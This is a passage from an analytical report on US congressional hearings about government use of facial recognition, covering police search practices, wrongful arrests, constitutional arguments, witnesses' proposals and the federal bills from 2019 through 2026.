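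Garvie also found at least half a dozen departments that allowed searches with sketches. In a 2013 experiment, researchers used sketches to search 10,000 photos. The right person was among the top 200 candidates in 4 to 7 percent of searches. Picking 200 photos at random would have included the right person 2 percent of the time.

New York detectives also edited photos. They replaced closed eyes with open ones from the internet, pasted a model's lips over an open mouth, and mirrored half a face to make a whole one. Software cannot distinguish the suspect's features from the added ones, so it may give a high score to a partly invented face. A reviewer can catch some errors by checking the original photo, but a sketch has no original photo to check.

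Garvie told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that a better algorithm would not necessarily make police searches more reliable. These methods show why, though they do not prove that the people arrested were innocent. She also said that some officers arrested people based on a search alone, against their departments' policies. In one New York case, police texted a witness a single photo and asked whether this was the man. That question encourages the witness to say yes, and because the software picks people who look alike, the witness may mistake a lookalike for the culprit.

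### What defendants learn

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must give the defence material evidence that favours the accused. A candidate list could qualify if it contained other plausible suspects. Garvie described an example from the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, in which police charged a man whose match scored 70 percent although another man had scored 90. Police may have had good reason to rule out the higher scorer, but a defence lawyer would want to know about him.

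Defendants rarely learned that police had used a face search in their cases. The public defender in Pinellas County, Florida, where the sheriff ran a large face search system, reported that in 15 years he had never received information about these searches as Brady evidence. Clay asked Del Greco how often the FBI had told defendants about a face search. She said she did not believe telling them was part of the process, and later said prosecutors must decide case by case what to disclose.

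Undercover officers in Jacksonville, Florida, bought $50 worth of drugs from a man and secretly photographed him. A facial recognition search using the poor-quality photo suggested Willie Lynch, the officers agreed that he was the seller, and a jury convicted him. Guliani told members that the match had a low confidence score and that Lynch could not get information about the algorithm's reliability. A Florida appeals court had upheld the conviction in December 2018, finding that he had not shown that photos of the other possible matches would have changed the outcome. This was hard to show because he had never seen them. The case does not establish that the software misidentified him.

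### Live cameras in Britain

Witnesses cited evidence on live facial recognition from Britain, where police had compared passing faces with watch lists and published some results. Buolamwini, citing a report by the privacy group Big Brother Watch, described "false positive match rates of over 90 percent" and said more than 2,400 innocent people had been misidentified. Guliani put the "inaccuracy rate" at 95 percent.

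These percentages are shares of the system's alerts, not of everyone scanned. Suppose cameras scan 50,000 people, 10 of whom are on a watch list. The system correctly flags 9 of them and wrongly flags 100 other people. About 92 percent of its 109 alerts are wrong, so an officer has little reason to trust any one alert. But an ordinary passer-by's risk of being misidentified is only about 0.2 percent, because the system wrongly flags just 100 of the 50,000 people it scans.

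Chicago and Detroit had live systems. Garvie told members that Chicago said it did not use its software and that Detroit did not deny using its own.

### Detroit's wrongful arrest

On 9 January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in a Detroit suburb for a theft he had not committed. Six days later, the committee held a hearing for which Detroit's police chief, James Craig, supplied a statement.

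Someone stole watches from a Detroit shop in October 2018. Michigan State Police ran a facial recognition search on a still from the shop's security video, and the results included an old driver's licence photo of Williams. Detroit police put that photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but not seen the theft in person. She picked Williams. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

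Members could not have asked about Williams's arrest in January, because it did not become widely known until June. Craig then said that his department would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time if it relied on the software alone, which its policy forbade. People had reviewed the result in Williams's case, but the line-up added almost nothing because the contractor was working from the same poor video as the software. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face search, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

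His case shows that a face search can lead to a wrongful arrest even when police take further steps, but not how often this happens. New York police counted 3,817 possible matches between October 2011 and April 2017, which led to 2,878 arrests, and recorded five misidentifications. That is about one in 760 matches, but it includes only mistakes that the department recognised. An innocent person who pleaded guilty to a minor charge would have counted as a success. To estimate the true rate, researchers would need a record of every search and an independent check of its outcome.

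### Federal use since the hearings

Federal agencies now use facial recognition in ways well beyond what their witnesses described in 2019. In 2023, GAO found that the FBI had told internal stakeholders certain staff had to take training before using one facial recognition service. In practice, the bureau only recommended the training, and few of those staff had completed it.

More than 200 airports now have the one-to-one TSA check that Gould described, and passengers can still decline it. Under a rule that took effect on 26 December 2025, CBP may photograph all noncitizens when they enter or leave the country.

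The sharpest change came in 2025, when officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using Mobile Fortify on the street. The phone app photographs a person's face and searches government records for a match. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory of AI systems, published in January 2026, lists the supplier as NEC, whose cameras and algorithm TSA was testing in 2019. According to an internal department document, people cannot opt out of being scanned by ICE officers, unlike the airport passengers in Gould's account.

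## Constitutional arguments, proposed limits and the bills that followed

The lawyers who testified in May believed that the Constitution limited police use of facial recognition, but they did not expect courts to enforce those limits soon. They asked Congress to write rules instead.

### The Fourth Amendment and *Carpenter*

Ferguson (2019), in *Written Testimony of Professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson*, urged Congress to act, arguing that courts apply the Fourth Amendment case by case, too slowly to keep up with new surveillance. He cited Justice Samuel Alito, who had written in a 2014 case on phone searches that leaving privacy mainly to the federal courts would be unfortunate.

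The witnesses relied most on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had used, under a court order that required less than probable cause. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that police generally need a warrant for such records, at least when they cover seven days or more, because they reveal a detailed history of a person's movements. The Court left the Stored Communications Act standing but held that an order under it was not enough for these records. Ferguson said incorrectly that the Court had struck down provisions of the act.

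Garvie argued that facial recognition allows exactly the kind of monitoring the Court had condemned. Her argument is strong against a network of cameras that identifies passers-by and stores the results, because it would produce a history much like Carpenter's phone records. Ferguson thought the Court might well find such a network unconstitutional.

A single search is harder to fit under the ruling. When police compare one still image with a gallery of mug shots, they may learn a person's name, but not where that person has been for four months. The majority also called its decision narrow and said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. Most of the FBI and local police searches that members heard about therefore fall outside *Carpenter*.

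Guliani told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that police use of the technology was not consistent with the Constitution. When Cummings asked about court cases, she acknowledged that no federal appeals court had directly ruled on live facial recognition or on searches of licence photos. She blamed this largely on secrecy, because defendants cannot challenge a search they never hear about.

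A federal appeals court extended *Carpenter* to aerial cameras in 2021. It held that Baltimore police had violated the Fourth Amendment by filming the city from planes, because the stored footage let them reconstruct people's movements. The images were too coarse to show faces, so the ruling supports the argument about tracking but does not settle whether police need a warrant to identify someone from a photo.

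Kelly Armstrong, a North Dakota Republican and former criminal defence lawyer, raised a different problem in January. Courts usually enforce the Fourth Amendment by excluding evidence that police obtained illegally. A judge can exclude drugs or a gun, he said, but not a person's identity. If police broke the rules on face searches and found the right man, he could still be prosecuted. Armstrong therefore wanted any new law to include its own rule excluding the results of illegal searches.

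### The First Amendment and *NAACP v. Alabama*

In the 1950s Alabama demanded that the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, hand over the names of its members in the state. The NAACP showed that members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that the NAACP could keep its list private, because forced disclosure would deter people from joining.

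Jordan asked whether facial recognition amounted to constant disclosure of the same kind, and Ferguson agreed that it was "the same First Amendment problem". The comparison is strongest when police identify everyone at a rally, because that gives them something close to a membership list. But Alabama had ordered an organisation to hand over private records, whereas marchers show their faces in public.

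People who stay away from a protest because they fear cameras would also have trouble suing. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Court rejected a suit by activists who said Army monitoring of political activity had discouraged them from speaking. It held that they had not shown a specific harm. Garvie's evidence that people would change their behaviour was a 2011 warning from a working group that included the FBI. The warning shows that police took the risk seriously, but it does not measure how many people would stay at home.

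The witnesses' equal protection argument faced a similar difficulty. Garvie said San Diego had found that its police used face recognition up to two and a half times as often on African Americans as on anyone else. But courts generally require proof that officials meant to discriminate, and a difference in rates alone does not prove that. Ocasio-Cortez instead raised the right to privacy in *Roe v. Wade*. Guliani would say only that the case had addressed privacy. The Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022.

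### "Probable cause plus"

Ferguson's proposed ban on scanning people without individual suspicion would apply to all ordinary law enforcement and cover live video, stored footage and images held by private companies.

He based his standard for targeted searches, "probable cause plus", on the federal Wiretap Act. Officers would have to:

- swear in an affidavit that they have probable cause;
- show that they have taken care to limit the collection of other people's faces;
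- document the search, so that others can later check who ran it and how.

The second requirement responds to a problem that Justin Amash of Michigan raised. He asked whether cameras could look for one suspect without gathering information on innocent people. Garvie said they could not, because the software has to scan every face to find the suspect's. Even if a warrant named only one person, the software would still scan everyone who walked past.

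The standard would stop requests like two from Vermont, neither of which appears to have involved probable cause. According to Guliani, one sought a match for a fugitive's girlfriend, whom nobody suspected of a crime, and the other concerned someone who had asked worrying questions in a gun shop.

ITIF saw less need for a check at that stage, since police already need probable cause to arrest anyone. It argued that face searches would make it practical to investigate minor crimes that police often ignore, such as parcel thefts. Tlaib asked whether a warrant would slow officers down too much. Ferguson did not think it would, because judges can now approve warrants on a tablet.

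His standard would do less to prevent bad searches. The New York detectives who used Woody Harrelson's photo had a recording of an apparent theft, so they might well have persuaded a judge that they had probable cause. To catch the problem, the judge would also have had to ask which photo they planned to use.

### Moratoriums and the alternatives

The witnesses differed over what should stop, and for how long.

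| Witness | What would stop | What could continue or resume |
|---|---|---|
| Buolamwini | Police use, until research shows the technology is mature | Other uses, judged case by case and with consent |
| Garvie | Police use, until lawmakers set rules | Possibly identifying a person in custody when fingerprints fail |
| Guliani | Police use, until Congress decides what to allow; live tracking and use at protests permanently | Any uses that Congress approves after studying the harms |
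| Whittaker | Government and commercial use in sensitive areas | Uses that the affected communities accept |
| Leong | Commercial use without express consent, with few exceptions; use in schools | Services that people choose to join |
| Alexander | Use by untrained officers or without a policy | Police use under common standards |
| Castro | Tracking people's movements without a warrant | Most other uses, with performance standards for federal purchases |

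Cummings asked Buolamwini when a moratorium should end ("Until what?"), and she answered that it should last until there was sufficient scientific evidence that the technology was mature. Under that condition, better software could end the moratorium before Congress had passed any rules, though Buolamwini wanted rules too and warned that accurate systems could also be abused. Guliani's condition avoids this problem because it depends on a decision by lawmakers, but Congress could put that decision off indefinitely.

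Castro and Whittaker disagreed about what testing could achieve. Castro wanted NIST to test more commercial systems, including cloud services, and the government's purchasing agency to set limits on error rates. Whittaker told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that weak standards could hide harm, because a company could pass a narrow test and call its product safe however the buyer used it. A landlord could use even a perfectly accurate entry system to harass tenants, a fear residents of a Brooklyn housing complex had raised.

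Leong's consent rule suits a hotel that offers faster check-in to guests who enrol. Castro pointed out that it does not suit every use, because sex offenders are unlikely to agree to join a database meant to detect them. Whittaker doubted that consent still meant much. IBM had collected a million photos from the website Flickr, where many people had posted them before anyone could use facial recognition on that scale. Leong did not think consent could justify everything. In written testimony quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Director of AI & Ethics Testifies Before Congress on Facial Recognition*, she asked whether some systems were too risky to use regardless of their benefits.

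Guliani praised an Illinois law that requires consent and lets people sue companies that break it. Castro opposed that right because it would raise costs for businesses and eventually consumers. The Illinois law remains in force, but the state limited damages in 2024, so repeated scans of one person no longer multiply what a company owes.

Alexander opposed a moratorium but favored strict requirements, and he put much of the burden on software makers. He said they should have to meet a standard set with scientists, lawyers and police, and that a product that failed should have no place in society.

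Parker made the fullest case against bans. He argued that lawmakers should restrict harmful uses rather than the technology, and that a moratorium would take away a tool that had become essential to public safety. He said investigators had used facial recognition in almost 40,000 trafficking cases in North America, identifying 9,000 missing children and more than 10,000 traffickers. He also described how New York detectives identified, within an hour, a man who had caused a bomb scare by leaving rice cookers in a subway station.

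These examples are a good reason not to ban every search, but they provide little evidence about the harm of allowing them. Armstrong asked how many people police had misidentified and stopped in such cases. Parker gave no figure, but he said that detectives in the subway case had looked through hundreds of possible matches, so people did much of the identification.

### San Francisco and the question of local bans

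Witnesses disagreed about San Francisco's ban. Guliani urged Congress to follow the city's lead, while Alexander called a ban an understandable overreaction. Jordan worried in January that local bans would create a patchwork of laws and interfere with legitimate uses. Ferguson wanted federal law to set a minimum that cities and states could exceed, while Castro wanted a national consumer privacy law that would override state laws.

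San Francisco amended its facial recognition ban in December 2019 so that city employees could keep phones that unlock by recognizing a face. In March 2024 voters loosened the city's broader surveillance rules, letting police try new technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval.

Lynch of Massachusetts put proposals for a state moratorium into the May record, and Pressley, also of Massachusetts, mentioned a proposed ban in Somerville. Carson's *At House hearing, lawmakers want answers on facial recognition from TSA, FBI* reports that Somerville had adopted a moratorium by the June hearing. Massachusetts did not halt police use, but a law passed in December 2020 requires police to get a judge's order for most searches. They can get one without showing probable cause.

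### What the parties shared

Members of both parties objected to police identifying people at rallies and to agencies adopting the technology without a vote. The House Oversight Committee's *Oversight Committee Held Bipartisan Hearing on Federal Agencies' Use of Facial Recognition* (2019) reported strong support from both sides for more transparency. Even Higgins, a former police officer who defended searches of crime-scene images as the start of an investigation, opposed running live video of ordinary Americans through a database. His position on live surveillance was close to the ACLU's, and he said Jordan shared it.

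Committee members had different fears about facial recognition. Jordan pointed to the Internal Revenue Service's treatment of conservative groups and the FBI's misleading applications to a surveillance court. Many Democrats talked about race, policing and poor neighbourhoods. Tlaib, Pressley and Yvette Clarke of New York sponsored the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act, which would have banned the technology in federally funded housing.

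The dispute over accuracy did not follow party lines. Meadows said he worried less about software misidentifying Gomez than about it identifying him correctly and the government misusing the result. Lynch, a Democrat, also considered accurate systems more dangerous, partly because companies and agencies had failed to keep biometric data secure. Gerald Connolly of Virginia warned fellow Democrats that an argument based on false matches would fail as the software improved. Gomez replied that even rare errors matter to the person who goes to jail or loses a job. A law can address both concerns, but an accuracy standard alone would not address Meadows's.

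In May, Jordan had called for a "time out", which everyone could support while it remained vague. By January he had explained that he wanted federal agencies to list their uses of facial recognition and stop expanding them in the meantime. Existing searches would continue and private companies would be unaffected. Guliani and Buolamwini wanted police to stop using the technology altogether, and several Democrats wanted limits on companies too.

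### The bills of 2019

The Senate already had a bill on commercial use, introduced in March 2019 by Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. It would have required companies to obtain consent before using facial recognition on customers, but it never came to a vote.

Eliot Engel, a New York Democrat, introduced the FACE Protection Act on 25 July 2019. It would have barred federal agencies from using facial recognition without a federal court order. LegiScan's *FACE Protection Act of 2019* (2019) lists eight sponsors, all Democrats, including committee members Norton and DeSaulnier. The House referred the bill to Cummings's committee, which did not advance it.

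The committee's leaders were discussing a narrower limit. That August, Biometric Update's *U.S. House Committee in talks to restrict federal funding for facial biometrics* relayed a Politico report that they might block money for new or expanded federal uses of the technology. Jordan hoped for quick progress in September, but the talks were mainly among staff and had not produced a final proposal. Cummings said he personally thought the committee should consider a broad moratorium, which went further than Jordan's plan.

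In November, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced a Senate bill that would have required federal agents to get a court order before tracking a person with facial recognition for more than 72 hours. The bill was close to Castro's proposal and to the reasoning in *Carpenter*, and it did not restrict single searches. It also died in committee.

### Maloney's promise and the first moratorium bill

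Maloney opened the January 2020 hearing by promising that the committee would introduce a bill and mark it up (debate, amend and vote on it) "in the very near future". Jordan said that he had a bill too and that the two staffs had been working together for a year. Defense Daily described a comprehensive Democratic bill and a separate Republican one about the federal government's own use of facial recognition. No committee bill appears to have reached a markup before that Congress ended in January 2021.

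Senators Cory Booker of New Jersey and Jeff Merkley of Oregon, both Democrats, introduced the first bill, the Ethical Use of Facial Recognition Act, in February 2020. It would have halted federal use until Congress passed a law on the technology, with an exception for police who had a warrant. It would also have barred state and local governments from spending federal money on facial recognition. A commission would have had 18 months to recommend rules.

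Nextgov's *Senators Call for a Moratorium on Government's Use of Facial Recognition* (2020) quoted two critics who wanted stronger limits. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, feared that a short pause followed by rushed legislation would produce weak rules that suited the industry. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center welcomed the bill but objected that it did not address companies or the face data that agencies already held. The bill died in committee.

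### June 2020 and the reasons for delay

After police killed George Floyd in May 2020, protests spread across the country. In June IBM said it would leave the facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would temporarily stop selling the technology to police.

Gomez told VentureBeat that the committee was still working on a moratorium bill, and that he wanted a moratorium of more than a year. He said the bill had been delayed because the committee lost momentum when Cummings died, and coronavirus legislation then took priority. Talks with Republicans were continuing, but if Republicans moved too slowly he favoured a bill from Democrats alone, which he accepted would be harder to pass in the Senate.

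It is uncertain whether Cummings's death and the pandemic stopped the bill, though the pandemic did take over Congress's agenda. The leaders had no agreed text in August 2019, while Cummings was alive, and the parties were preparing separate bills in January 2020, before the pandemic reached Congress. Their disagreement over how much use of facial recognition to halt could have blocked a law anyway.

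Changes among Republicans may also have affected the talks. Meadows left Congress in March 2020 to become President Trump's chief of staff, and Jordan became the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee that spring. Both had pushed for a bill, and the Oversight Committee lost much of their attention. Gomez did not blame their moves, however, and any effect is conjecture.

On 25 June 2020 Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, with an identical bill in the Senate. It went much further than Jordan's pause:

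- Federal agencies could not acquire or use facial recognition until Congress authorised a specific use by a named agency.
- The federal government could not use illegally obtained results as evidence, except to prove a violation of the act.
- People harmed by a violation could sue.
- States and cities would lose certain police grants unless they adopted similar limits.

The evidence rule resembled the one Armstrong had requested, but no Republican, including him, sponsored the bill. LegiScan's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2020* (2020) lists 18 Democrats as sponsors, including Pressley, Tlaib, Norton and Haaland from the Oversight Committee, but not Maloney or Gomez. The House referred the bill first to the Judiciary Committee, and it died without a vote. Supporters introduced new versions in 2021 and 2023, which also failed.

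### From a moratorium to warrants

In September 2022 Gomez joined Ted Lieu of California, Sheila Jackson Lee of Texas and Clarke in introducing the Facial Recognition Act, which would let police keep using the technology but require a warrant showing probable cause that someone had committed a serious violent felony. According to MeriTalk, the bill would also bar police from using it to record how people exercised their constitutional rights, or from arresting someone solely because of a match. Agencies would have to audit their systems regularly and suspend any that failed.

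Unlike Ferguson's plan, the bill would have limited searches to violent crimes. That would have ruled out the search for the New York beer thief, along with searches for the parcel thieves that ITIF hoped police would pursue. Every six months, police would also have had to delete from their mug shot galleries photos of minors and of people who were never charged, had their charges dismissed or were acquitted. The sponsors introduced another version in 2023, but neither became law.

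In September 2024 the US Commission on Civil Rights, an advisory body, reported that no federal law expressly regulated the government's use of facial recognition. Later bills have focused on particular agencies. In May 2025 Merkley and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the Traveler Privacy Protection Act to protect passengers' right to refuse TSA's face scans. A Senate committee scheduled a vote for that July, then took the bill off its agenda. In February 2026, after ICE officers had begun scanning faces on the street, Jayapal and several Democratic senators proposed the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would bar ICE and CBP from using facial recognition.
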